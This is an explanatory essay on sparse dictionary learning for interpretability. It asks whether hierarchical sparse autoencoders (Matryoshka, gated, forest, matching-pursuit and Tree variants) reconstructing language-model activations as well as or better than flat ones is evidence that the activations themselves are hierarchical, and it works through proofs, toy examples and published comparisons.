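# Does a better reconstruction–sparsity trade-off show that neural activations are hierarchical?

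## What is compared when a flat dictionary is set against a hierarchical one?

At every layer, a language model represents each token (a word or a fragment of one) as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called an *activation*. A single number in this vector seldom means anything by itself. Sparse dictionary learning uses many activations to learn a long list of directions, such that a sum of only a few of them comes close to any given activation. Each direction is called an *atom*, and the list is called a *dictionary*. Interpretability researchers, who study what networks compute and how, hope that the atoms will match concepts a person can recognise.

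Most dictionaries are flat, meaning that any set of atoms may be active together. Several research groups have recently built hierarchical ones, in which the architecture, the training loss or the order of encoding relates general atoms ("dog") to specific ones ("corgi"). These groups usually compare how well the new dictionary reconstructs activations with how well a flat dictionary does using about as many atoms at a time. Whether matching or better reconstruction shows that the activations themselves contain a hierarchy depends on what the comparison measures and on what "hierarchical" means, which varies a good deal from paper to paper.

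### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for learning a dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer. For an activation $x$ with $n$ entries and a dictionary of $m$ atoms, where $m$ is normally much larger than $n$, its encoder and decoder are

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The columns $d_1, \dots, d_m$ of the decoder matrix are the atoms. The entry $f_i(x)$ is the *latent* for atom $i$, the coefficient that says how strongly the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ uses it, so that $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$. The function $\sigma$ keeps latents from going negative and sets most of them to zero. (Many papers use the word "feature" for the atom, the latent and the concept alike.)

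Training minimises the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$ while something holds down the number of nonzero latents. Early SAEs added a penalty on the sum of the latents, weighted by a coefficient $\lambda$. As Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues explain in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, that penalty also shrinks the latents that ought to stay, and the reconstructions come out systematically too small. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty in favour of a hard rule:

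$$f(x) = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big),$$

where TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and zeroes the rest, and $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned offset. The loss is then the squared error alone, and the researcher chooses the sparsity instead of hunting for a $\lambda$ that happens to produce it.

TopK keeps the same number of latents, $k$, for every activation, however little there is to describe. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead keep the $B \times k$ largest latents across a batch of $B$ activations. The average per activation stays at $k$, but individual counts vary, and in one SAE they inspected, the counts ranged from one to more than 80. Because this selection depends on which activations share a batch, they replace it after training with a fixed threshold $\theta$ and set any latent below it to zero. They estimate $\theta$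 by taking the smallest positive latent in each batch and averaging over many batches. The average number of latents on new text is therefore close to $k$ but not exactly $k$. This method is still in use, including for every SAE in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

### Measures and the frontier

*L0* is the average number of nonzero latents per activation, $\mathbb{E}_x \|f(x)\|_0$. A lower L0 means a sparser representation. A dictionary with 65,536 atoms and an L0 of 40 uses, on average, 40 of those atoms to represent an activation.

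For the quality of the reconstruction there are two common measures. *Variance explained* sets the squared error against the spread of the activations around their mean $\mu$:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}_x\|x - \mu\|_2^2}.$$

A value of 0.70 means that 30 percent of the variance is unexplained. The measure treats all directions alike, so an error in a direction that does not affect the rest of the network counts as much as an equally large error in one the network depends on.

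*Downstream loss* comes closer to what the network does with the activation. The experimenter runs the language model on text, swaps the activation at one layer for its reconstruction, lets the remaining layers finish, and records the next-token loss. Papers report this loss directly, or its rise over the intact model, or a normalised score. The score that Rajamanoharan and colleagues use, "loss recovered", is

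$$1 - \frac{\text{CE}(\hat{x}) - \text{CE}(x)}{\text{CE}(0) - \text{CE}(x)},$$

where CE is the model's average next-token loss with the reconstruction, the original activation or a vector of zeros in place. The normalisation needs care. In Gemma-7B, an open model from Google, putting zeros in the residual stream at layer 20 (the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to) raises the loss from 2.54 to 19.59. One percentage point of loss recovered is then worth 0.17 of loss. Zeroing only the output of that layer's feed-forward block raises the loss to 2.69, and there a percentage point is worth about 0.0015. For two dictionaries trained at the same place in the same model the choice of score does not change the ranking, but a figure of 99 percent means little until one knows where it comes from.

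Each trained SAE gives one point, consisting of its L0 and its reconstruction quality. Neither number alone can rank dictionaries, because allowing more active latents normally improves reconstruction. Researchers therefore train several SAEs that differ only in their sparsity setting, plot quality against L0, and join the best points into a curve called the *frontier*. Rajamanoharan and colleagues varied $\lambda$ to draw theirs, and the BatchTopK study used $k = 16$, 32 and 64. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained five hierarchical SAEs with L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320.

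One way to compare two designs is to fix L0, the average number of active latents, and compare how well each reconstructs the activations. At an L0 of 40, for instance, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70 percent of the variance and a flat BatchTopK SAE explained 72 percent. Another way is to fix the reconstruction quality and compare how many active latents each design needs to reach it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues did this when they reported that their Gated SAE achieved comparable fidelity with half as many active latents. The Gated SAE is also a flat dictionary, because its gate decides which latents are on without using parent-child relationships. If one design reconstructs better than the other at every L0, papers call the difference a Pareto improvement.

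### Splitting and absorption

Much of the work on hierarchical dictionaries began with two faults of flat ones. One is *feature splitting*, which appears as dictionaries grow. A small dictionary may have one latent for punctuation marks, while a larger one may have separate latents for full stops, commas and question marks, but none for punctuation in general. Bussmann and colleagues point out that the general punctuation direction is still present, because the direction of each specific latent now includes it.

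In *absorption*, a general latent fails to fire on some of the inputs it should cover. For example, a latent for female names may fire on other names but skip "Lily", because a separate "Lily" latent already includes the female-name direction and one active latent can replace two. Bussmann and colleagues found this in a four-layer model trained on children's stories. A general latent in a dictionary of 300 atoms fired on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue", but its counterpart in a dictionary of 1,000 no longer fired on "Lily". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term and proves, for a simple case with one parent and one child, that reconstruction can stay perfect at every degree of absorption. Reconstruction error alone may therefore not reveal absorption.

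Researchers disagree about what splitting means. Bussmann and colleagues see it as a distortion that the sparsity objective introduces. Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, see it as direct evidence of a hierarchy in the model and build their dictionary to exploit it. Both groups assume that the underlying concepts are nested, so neither interpretation tests that assumption.

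### Four things called hierarchical

A Matryoshka SAE puts its atoms in a fixed order and trains nested prefixes of the list, each to reconstruct the activation on its own. In Bussmann and colleagues' main experiment, the prefixes held 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 atoms, and the loss was the sum of the five squared errors. The earliest atoms are used in all five reconstructions, which pushes them towards general concepts and leaves the details to later atoms.

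Some hierarchical SAEs let a child atom be active only when its parent is. In the two-level H-SAE (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025, *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*), each top-level atom has its own small SAE, which runs only when that atom is active and contributes a single child. "Corgi" cannot appear without "dog", so the set of active atoms always includes the parent of every child in it (a *parent-closed support*). The HiSAE in *Digging Deeper* (2026) gates its sub-latents the same way. The Tree SAE (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026, *Tree SAE*) combines gating with nested losses and moves inactive children to new parents during training.

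The forest SAE of Luo and colleagues (which they call HSAE, without the hyphen) trains four separate SAEs side by side, with 2,048 to 16,384 atoms each, and gives most atoms a parent in the next smaller dictionary. A coupling loss pulls each parent's contribution towards the sum of its children's, and at random points in training that sum replaces the parent's contribution. Each SAE still reconstructs the activation on its own, and a child can fire when its parent is inactive.

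The MP-SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) picks atoms one after another using matching pursuit, a classical algorithm. It takes the atom that best matches the activation, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats on what remains, called the residual. "Hierarchical" here means that atoms on different levels of a concept tree are orthogonal, while atoms on the same level need not be. Picking from the residual favours this arrangement because each new residual is orthogonal to the atom just subtracted.

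These designs differ in how much of the hierarchy remains after training. A Matryoshka SAE uses its nested losses only during training. In Bussmann and colleagues' code, it computes latents with the same encoder and BatchTopK step as an ordinary SAE, and the final reconstruction draws on the whole dictionary. Nothing in the trained network ties "comma" to "punctuation mark". A trained Matryoshka SAE is therefore a flat dictionary, with weights that a flat training run could in principle have reached. Muchane and colleagues make a similar point when they contrast their design with approaches that keep the "flat set structure". A single level of the forest SAE is also flat when evaluated alone, and matching pursuit allows any combination of atoms. Of these designs, only gating forbids some combinations at test time.

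If the trained network has no explicit tree, researchers have to look for one afterwards, typically by searching for pairs in which the supposed child fires only when the parent does. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, had to do this for every design they tested except the gated one. Their procedure also found a hierarchy of about 2,100 atoms in a plain TopK SAE trained on image embeddings, so a flat dictionary can contain considerable nested structure. Such searches also produce errors. In an SAE that Cao and colleagues examined, a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" appeared as a child of a latent for expressions of time ("today", "morning"). It is safer to take the label "hierarchical" as a description of how a dictionary was built or trained, not of what it has learned.

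### The inference

In these terms, the argument under examination runs as follows.

1. At equal L0, the hierarchical dictionary reconstructs the activations as well as the flat one, or better.
2. If the activations were hierarchical, that would explain the result.
3. So the activations are hierarchical.

This is not a valid deduction, since other things could explain the result too. It can still be a reasonable inference, and how strong it is depends on a ratio. Write $E$ for the result in step 1 and $H$ for the hypothesis that the activations are hierarchical. Then

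$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}.$$

Step 2 concerns only $P(E \mid H)$. Suppose that extra parameters, an easier optimisation problem or a lenient way of counting active latents would improve the hierarchical dictionary's curve just as much on activations with no hierarchy. The first fraction on the right, the likelihood ratio, would then be close to one, and the result should barely change anyone's confidence that the activations are hierarchical.

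Even step 2 is less certain than it seems, because the same belief about activations has led to opposite predictions about the frontier for different hierarchical dictionaries. Muchane and colleagues built the gated two-level SAE expecting that exploiting the hierarchy of meaning would improve the trade-off between reconstruction and interpretability. Bussmann and colleagues also believe that concepts are hierarchical, but they expected their hierarchical dictionary to reconstruct slightly worse, because its nested losses keep it from improving sparsity by splitting and absorbing its general latents. They write that they would have been surprised to see no mild degradation.

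If a gated dictionary only matches the reconstruction error of a flat one with the same atoms available and the same number active, then reaching that error did not require the combinations that the gate forbids. If the gated dictionary has a lower error, the gate cannot be the whole reason, because forbidding combinations does not by itself lower the smallest error attainable with a given set of atoms. Something else must have changed, perhaps the number of atoms, the encoder or the path that training took.

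Few authors argue for hierarchy from the reconstruction–sparsity frontier alone. Muchane and colleagues warn that an improvement in reconstruction "may not be meaningful" by itself, since many modifications improve accuracy but reduce interpretability. They are less worried about their own design because its added capacity is so constrained. They treat whether the SAE learned hierarchical semantics as a separate question and answer it mainly with examples of parent and child latents. But their closing discussion combines the two questions. They ask whether one can improve the frontier "by exploiting the hierarchical structure of semantics" and answer that one can, so a reader could easily conclude that the improved frontier had established the structure.

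The conclusion in step 3 is ambiguous as well, and the three claims it may stand for need different evidence.

The claim that activations are hierarchical may be about the statistics of the data. Some properties occur only where others do. For example, every comma is a punctuation mark, and every corgi is a dog. Bussmann and colleagues build this pattern into a toy dataset, where artificial features form a tree and a child can be present only if its parent is. Hierarchy in this sense is a pattern of co-occurrence, and it may come from the text, or from the world the text describes, rather than from anything the network adds.

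The claim that activations are hierarchical may instead be about the geometry of the representation. Muchane and colleagues draw on earlier work by Kiho Park and others, which found that a language model represents "corgi" as the sum of a "dog" vector and a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs, and that the distinguishing vectors for all breeds lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Nested statistics do not guarantee this geometry, because a network could give each breed an unrelated direction with no shared "dog" component even though every corgi is a dog. Luo and colleagues make the geometric claim for their forest SAE. They write that the SAE does not merely impose the hierarchy, and they point to two-dimensional maps in which activations that trigger sibling atoms lie close together. The maps are weaker evidence than they seem, because by default the method assigns children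 to parents by the similarity of their encoder vectors. Atoms with similar encoder vectors tend to respond to similar activations, so some clustering of siblings is expected anyway.

Alternatively, the claim that activations are hierarchical may be about *what the network uses*, meaning that later layers use the "dog" component whichever breed is present. Rajamanoharan and colleagues say they hope that the features an SAE learns match the representations the language model actually uses, but they call it an open question whether SAEs are especially likely to find those representations. Even if every corgi activation contains a "dog" component, the network might use only the breed-specific component. To find out, an experimenter has to change the "dog" component alone and observe how later layers respond. Variance explained doesn't involve later layers. Downstream loss is measured by replacing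 the entire activation at once, so it cannot separate the parent's share of the effect from the child's.

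## Can a hierarchical dictionary beat a flat one in principle?

A hierarchical dictionary cannot reconstruct better than a flat one if both have the same number of atoms and active latents, the best possible encoding and training, and unlimited data. The proof is useful mainly for its assumptions, because a hierarchical dictionary that does reconstruct better must violate at least one of them.

### The containment argument

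Take a dictionary $D$ of $m$ atoms and arrange the atoms in a forest, so that each atom is either a root or has one parent. A flat dictionary may switch on any set of at most $k$ atoms. Call the collection of all such sets $\mathcal{F}_k$, and let $\mathcal{H}_k$ contain only the parent-closed ones. For either collection $\mathcal{C}$, the smallest error that any dictionary of $m$ atoms can reach is

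$$E(\mathcal{C}) = \min_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_{S \in \mathcal{C}}\;\; \min_{z \ge 0,\ \text{supp}(z) \subseteq S} \|x - Dz\|_2^2\Big],$$

where $S$ is the set of atoms switched on and $z$ holds their latents. For one activation and one dictionary, the inner minimum is the error of the best code. Every set in $\mathcal{H}_k$ is also in $\mathcal{F}_k$, so the flat dictionary picks from a list that includes all the hierarchical dictionary's options, and its best code is at least as good. This holds for each activation and therefore for the average. It also holds for each $D$ and therefore for the best $D$. Hence

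$$E(\mathcal{F}_k) \le E(\mathcal{H}_k).$$

The same reasoning applies to methods such as BatchTopK that fix only the average number of active latents. A flat dictionary can also use any encoding rule that activates parent-closed sets and averages $k$ active latents. The argument is simpler for a Matryoshka SAE because the trained network is already a flat dictionary.

A trained dictionary does not reach its optimum. Write its measured error as the optimum plus a gap $g$, which collects everything that encoding, training and limited data add. Then

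$$\text{error}_{\text{flat}} - \text{error}_{\text{hier}} = (g_{\text{flat}} - g_{\text{hier}}) - \big(E(\mathcal{H}_k) - E(\mathcal{F}_k)\big).$$

The last bracket is never negative, so if the hierarchical dictionary outperforms the flat one by some amount at equal budgets, the flat dictionary's gap must exceed the hierarchical one's by at least that amount.

### Where the assumptions can fail

The comparison requires both dictionaries to have the same number of atoms and to count active latents the same way. If 1,000 top-level atoms have ten children each and the flat dictionary has only 1,000 atoms in total, the hierarchical one has 11,000 directions available, and $\mathcal{H}_k$ is no longer a subset of $\mathcal{F}_k$. If a researcher counts an active parent and its active child as one latent instead of two, a hierarchical dictionary with a nominal L0 of 40 can combine up to 80 directions.

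The error in the formula is squared error. A version of the argument holds for downstream loss, but only if both dictionaries minimise downstream loss. Normally both minimise squared error in training, so a hierarchical dictionary could have lower downstream loss than a flat one without contradicting the argument.

The formula also assumes that each activation gets its best code. Finding that code requires a search over sets of atoms, but an SAE encoder uses only one matrix multiplication and a threshold. A hierarchy rules out most of these sets, which might make good codes easier to compute and so reduce the amortisation gap, the extra error from using the encoder's code instead of the best one. With limited data, the flat dictionary can also fit chance patterns in the training sample because it is less constrained, and this would raise its error on new text.

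Training can also miss the best dictionary, so theorems about optimal dictionaries need not describe trained ones. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, generated data in 64 dimensions from 256 known features, some of them in nested pairs whose child never fires without its parent. In theory, the best dictionary for a single nested pair has one atom for the parent and one for parent and child combined. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs under a protocol fixed in advance and 3,300 more with a faster optimiser. None recovered all the features, and none contained a combined atom. (A third of the 3,300 had too few atoms for full recovery.) The 200 main SAEs still reconstructed the data nearly perfectly, but their codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the ones that generated it. These were early-style SAEs, which penalise the sum of the latents, and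 they kept roughly a quarter to a half of their atoms active. The size of the failure may therefore not carry over to TopK SAEs with an L0 of 40.

Nested concepts may themselves cause training to get stuck. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) shows that they produce absorbed activation patterns, which it connects to partial minima of the training loss.

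### Hierarchical data can favour the flat dictionary

The containment argument allows a tie, but an example from *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) shows that the two kinds of dictionary need not tie even when the data really are hierarchical. The concepts are "animal" and "bird", and every bird is an animal. Suppose that 20 percent of activations contain an animal and 10 percent contain a bird. Let $a$ and $b$ be perpendicular unit vectors, with $a$ for "animal" and $b$ for what distinguishes a bird from other animals.

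| What is present | Probability | Activation | Active latents with atoms $a$ and $b$ | Active latents with atoms $a$ and $a+b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No animal | 0.8 | $0$ | 0 | 0 |
| An animal, not a bird | 0.1 | $a$ | 1 | 1 |
| A bird | 0.1 | $a+b$ | 2 | 1 |
| Expected L0 | | | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly. The one with atoms $a$ and $b$ is faithful to the hierarchy, and its codes are parent-closed. The other shows complete absorption, because its "animal" latent stays off whenever a bird is present. This second dictionary needs a third fewer active latents than the first.

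Ayonrinde and colleagues give the faithful dictionary's L0 as $p_A + p_{B|A}$, where $p_A$ is the probability of an animal and $p_{B|A}$ is the probability that an animal is a bird. The second term should be $p_B$, because L0 here is the expected number of active latents, which is the sum of each latent's probability of being active. The "bird" latent is active with probability $p_B = p_A\,p_{B|A} = 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$, so the L0 is $p_A + p_B = 0.3$. The printed formula gives 0.7, which is impossible because two latents that fire only on animals can have an L0 of at most $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$. The error does not affect their conclusion that the faithful code has the higher L0.

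At an L0 of 0.2, with no bias in the decoder, the absorbed dictionary explains all the variance. The faithful one has to leave out one unit of squared length in a tenth of the activations, so its error is 0.1 against a total variance of 0.25, and it explains 60 percent. A gated dictionary could do somewhat better if it gave up its faithful atoms. Only the parent may fire alone, so at this L0 a single direction has to represent both $a$ and $a+b$. The best compromise lies between them and explains about 85 percent. The flat dictionary therefore reconstructs better at equal L0 even though the data are hierarchical by construction, and the gate moves the parent atom away from "animal".

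The absorbed dictionary could be better than this rival without being the best overall. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, criticises the usual derivation of absorption for leaving this possibility open. The derivation considers only one family of dictionaries, in which a number $\delta$ gradually moves the parent's contribution into the child's atom, so it does not establish that the best dictionary overall absorbs. In the animal–bird example, no dictionary without a bias can reconstruct perfectly with a lower L0 than the absorbed one, because every nonzero activation needs at least one latent, which makes the minimum L0 0.2.

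Merging also lowers L0 when concepts overlap without being nested. If A and B sometimes occur together, a dictionary can have separate atoms for "A only", "B only" and "both", which reduces its L0 from $p_A + p_B$ to $p_A + p_B - p_{A \wedge B}$ but requires a third atom. With nested concepts, one of the three cases never occurs (every bird is an animal), so two atoms are enough. Ayonrinde and colleagues conclude that hierarchical structures of this kind are "never beneficial when optimising for sparsity". They propose counting bits instead of latents, and by that measure the hierarchical dictionary does better on the same example.

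The older L1 penalty, on the sum of the latents, also favors the merged atom. With atoms of length one, the faithful code for a bird has latents that sum to 2, while the merged atom needs a single latent of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) proves a general condition that every optimal L1 dictionary must meet. It uses latents that have been shifted and rescaled to have a mean of zero and a minimum of −1. For any atom, the negative cosines between it and the other atoms must lie in the convex hull of the rescaled latents from all activations in which that atom is off, that is, among their weighted averages. Whenever "animal" is off, "bird" is off too, so the rescaled "bird" latent is −1 in all of those activations. The condition can then hold only if the cosine between the two atoms is exactly 1, which would make them the same atom.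 Therefore, no latent in an optimal L1 dictionary is active only when another latent is active.

Dorrell concludes that splitting is not evidence that networks lack hierarchies, because dictionary learning would split a hierarchy anyway. A flat dictionary's lead on the reconstruction–sparsity frontier is not clear evidence against hierarchy either, because hierarchy in the data may cause that lead.

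### Setting L0 below its true value

In the animal–bird example, the data contain 0.3 active concepts on average, and the comparison allows 0.2. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies this situation at a larger scale and without any hierarchy. Its main toy model has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between them. Each feature fires between 5 and 34.5 percent of the time, and 11 are active on average, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the true L0.

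They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 atoms at L0 values of 5, 11 and 18. The SAE learned every feature exactly at an L0 of 11, but at 5 every atom was a mixture of features. They then built an SAE by hand from the correct features and limited it to an L0 of 5. It had a squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE trained at that L0, so a researcher relying only on a frontier plot would reject the correct dictionary.

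A smaller model with five features, two active on average, shows the mechanism. One feature, $f_0$, tends to fire together with each of the others. When an SAE was initialised at the correct solution and trained at an L0 of 1.8, each of the other four atoms picked up a positive component of $f_0$. Such an atom reconstructs part of $f_0$ even when no latent is left to represent it separately, which lowers the error on average. When the correlations were negative, the atoms picked up a negative component instead. Two theorems in the paper show more generally that, below the true L0, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected squared error, so gradient descent moves away from it wherever training starts.

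A hierarchical dictionary that keeps its general and specific atoms clean should therefore reconstruct worse than a flat one at low L0. This fits the slight deficit that Bussmann and colleagues expected of their Matryoshka SAE. It also means that better reconstruction by a hierarchical dictionary at low L0 is harder to interpret as evidence of correct atoms, because correct atoms would have made reconstruction worse.

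It is unclear how much of the published frontier lies below the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate the true value from the cosine similarities between atoms, which in their toy model are smallest on average when L0 is correct. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, their estimate matches the L0 at which single latents best detect known concepts, and they conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. But a "true L0" exists only if the network has a definite list of features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that a network may itself merge correlated features. A dictionary that also merges them would not match the features that generated the data, but it would still describe the network correctly.

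### When parents disappear

In the animal–bird example, the child takes over the parent's direction. Conversely, a family of specific concepts can collapse into one general atom. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derive when this collapse becomes preferable in *HiPACE*. They also call it absorption, although the word usually means nearly the opposite, and they tabulate three meanings of the term to keep the claims distinct.

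Their model has a parent direction $v$ of length one and $K$ children $u_i = v + \alpha r_i$. The $r_i$ also have length one and are perpendicular to $v$ and to each other, and $\alpha$ says how much a child differs from its parent. Active children simply add up. If they form a set $J$ with $k$ members, the parent direction enters the sum $k$ times:

$$x = k\,v + \alpha \sum_{j \in J} r_j .$$

(Here $k$ counts active children, not the latents a dictionary may use.) The cost of a code is its squared error plus a price $\lambda$ for each active latent. A dictionary of child atoms reconstructs $x$ exactly and pays $\lambda k$. A dictionary with only the parent atom pays $\lambda$ once but misses all the $r_i$, for an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is cheaper when $\alpha^2 k + \lambda \le \lambda k$, or

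$$\lambda \ge \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With one active child there is no such threshold, and the parent alone never wins. With more active children the threshold falls towards $\alpha^2$.

A faithful dictionary would use $v$ for the family and the $r_i$ for the differences, and neither of these dictionaries does. Each child atom $u_i$ already includes the parent's direction, so the child dictionary shows complete absorption, in the usual sense of the term. The following objective values show how the faithful dictionary compares for two active children and $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, where $\lambda_c = 0.5$.

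| Code | Cost at $\lambda = 0.1$ | Cost at $\lambda = 0.4$ | Cost at $\lambda = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two child atoms | **0.20** | **0.80** | 1.20 |
| Parent alone | 0.60 | 0.90 | **1.10** |
| Parent and one difference | 0.45 | 1.05 | 1.45 |
| Parent and both differences | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.80 |

The faithful code never has the lowest loss, because in general it needs $k+1$ latents where the child atoms need $k$, which always adds $\lambda$ to the loss. Codes with the parent and only some of the differences do no better, since Zhang and colleagues show that no value of $\lambda$ makes any of them beat both the pure alternatives.

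They also offer a heuristic argument, rather than a theorem, about a Matryoshka SAE, assuming that its first atom learns the parent direction. The only remaining choice is whether to use a latent for each difference, and the threshold drops to $\alpha^2$ regardless of the number of active children. At $\lambda = 0.4$, such a dictionary would use only the parent and have a loss of 0.90, compared with 0.80 for the flat one.

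The threshold formula agreed with simulated data in all 30 settings tested, but that test computed the loss of the two codes directly, without training. TopK SAEs trained on similar data switched within one step of the predicted budget in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, they kept a parent atom alongside the differences. The evidence for real SAEs is more indirect. The paper used noun families from the lexical database WordNet and a public SAE for the small language model Pythia-160M. It measured how much better the SAE's atoms match a family's general direction than its members' directions. This gap correlated with the predicted threshold in the expected direction on held-out families (−0.61 at layer 6, −0.91 at layer 11), and random groupings did not reproduce the result. However, the preregistered measure correlated in the wrong direction (+0.41), and the successful one was developed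 afterwards on a separate set of families. The SAE also has a fixed number of active latents and no sparsity penalty $\lambda$, so the formula applies to it only by analogy.

### When parents come back

According to Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026), a flat dictionary can recover parents and children together if it is large enough and has the right sparsity. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a fixed list, and prove that larger dictionaries recover more of that list, starting with the most common features.

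Their theorem for hierarchies concerns families of one parent and two children. An active family always fires its parent and exactly one child, and the magnitudes of all active features vary continuously. The dictionary has $m$ atoms, uses no more latents than there are active features, and has an error within a constant factor of the best possible. Let $p_i$ be the probability that family $i$ is active, and let $T(n)$ be the sum of these probabilities over all families except the $n$ most common. The theorem guarantees three latents that fire almost exactly where the parent and each of the two children do, provided that

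$$p_i \ge C\,T\big(\lfloor m/3 \rfloor\big)$$

for a constant $C$ that does not depend on the size of the dictionary. As $m$ grows the right-hand side shrinks, and more families qualify. The guarantee covers when latents fire, not where atoms point. Part of the parent's direction can be subtracted from a child's atom and made up for by a larger parent latent, without any change in which latents are active.

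This seems to contradict the animal–bird example, where no increase in width would restore the parent at an L0 of 0.2. But in that example every bird produces the same activation, $a+b$, which one atom can represent. If "animal" and "bird" each vary in strength, the birds fill a two-dimensional region, and scaling a single atom covers only a line. Representing them then takes two latents whatever the atoms are, so absorption no longer reduces the number of active latents. An L1 penalty would still favor merging, because it penalizes the size of the latents, and using the merged atom makes their total smaller. So whether the flat optimum keeps the parent depends on how much the magnitudes vary and on the kind of sparsity the training imposes, even though hierarchy is present in every case.

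Peng and colleagues tested the prediction on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on about 90 million vectors each and looked for latents that matched known hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. On average, SAEs of the two largest sizes recovered every level of the hierarchies best.

The latents for words beginning with "a" changed as the dictionary grew. With 512 atoms, one latent fired on 88 to 100 percent of the test words in each of four groups, those beginning with "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 atoms, the best latent for "a" still fired on all the "ah" words but on only 24 to 39 percent of the other three groups, which had their own latents. With 131,072 atoms, a general latent again fired on at least 93 percent of each group, and the specific latents remained.

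The smaller dictionaries had 32 active latents and the largest had 128. When the authors gave the small ones 128 as well, the dip disappeared. They take this to mean that splitting may come mainly from too tight a limit on L0, which agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. They also argue that scaling reduces the need to build hierarchy into the dictionary. However, their results are for embeddings of whole texts, and they name the activations inside a language model as the next thing to test.

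If the result carries over, a large flat dictionary with enough active latents would learn nested codes on its own. A gated dictionary could then match it, but its performance would not be due to its architecture.

### What a tie shows

If the two optima are equal, the sets of atoms that the tree forbids are not needed. How much we can infer about the activations from this depends on which sets the tree forbids.

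If every atom is a root, the tree rules out no combination of atoms, so the hierarchical dictionary automatically ties with the flat one. A tree in which most atoms are roots is not much more restrictive. For example, if 900 of 1,000 atoms are roots and the other 100 are children of roots, 81 percent of the 499,500 possible pairs are parent-closed. With 100 roots and 900 children, only 1.2 percent are, and a tie would be more surprising.

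Counting forbidden sets can mislead, however. Suppose a dictionary has 65,536 atoms, with 40 active at a time, and one atom is the parent of all the others. Only sets that contain this root are allowed, which is about 0.06 percent of all sets of 40. But the dictionary can satisfy the constraint by keeping the root on all the time, and it then works as a flat dictionary with 39 free atoms. On almost any data, it would come close to tying with a flat dictionary that has 40 active atoms.

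A better test is how often the flat dictionary's codes break the rules of the tree. If the codes are already parent-closed for 95 percent of activations, imposing the tree on the same atoms can change the error only on the other 5 percent. A tie is informative when the flat dictionary often uses sets of latents that the tree forbids, and the hierarchical dictionary still does as well without an easy way around the constraint. The sparsity budget must also be tight enough to limit reconstruction. In the animal–bird example, both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly at any L0 of 0.3 or more, so a tie there would show only that the budget was loose.

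Equal measured errors are even weaker evidence of hierarchy because researchers compare trained dictionaries rather than optimal ones. By the formula for the gaps, when the measured errors are equal, any error the tree adds is exactly offset by the hierarchical dictionary's advantage in encoding, training or generalisation. Both amounts may be zero or large. Even if the tree adds no error, another tree of the same shape with randomly assigned parents might add none either.

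## What have the measured comparisons found?

Whether trained hierarchical dictionaries reconstruct activations better than flat ones has depended on the design. Bussmann and colleagues found that the Matryoshka SAE did slightly worse, Luo and colleagues found that their forest SAE did equally well, and Cao and colleagues found that the Tree SAE did better. The three studies' set-ups differ in almost every respect.

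| | Matryoshka SAE | Forest SAE | Tree SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | GPT-2 small, layer 5 |
| Atoms | 65,536 | 2,048 to 16,384, in four SAEs | 24,576 |
| Training data | 500 million tokens of the Pile | 100 million activations on MiniPile | 500 million tokens of the Pile |
| L0 | 20 to 320 | about 50 | 32 to 80 |
| Flat baseline | BatchTopK and five other designs | separate SAEs of the same four sizes | TopK |
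| Reconstruction against the flat baseline | slightly worse | equal | better |

(The Pile is a large public collection of text, and MiniPile is a small subset of it.) Reconstruction results differed in each of the three comparisons, but absorption was lower in the hierarchical dictionary in all three, except for the smallest of the four forest SAEs.

### The Matryoshka SAE: a small loss

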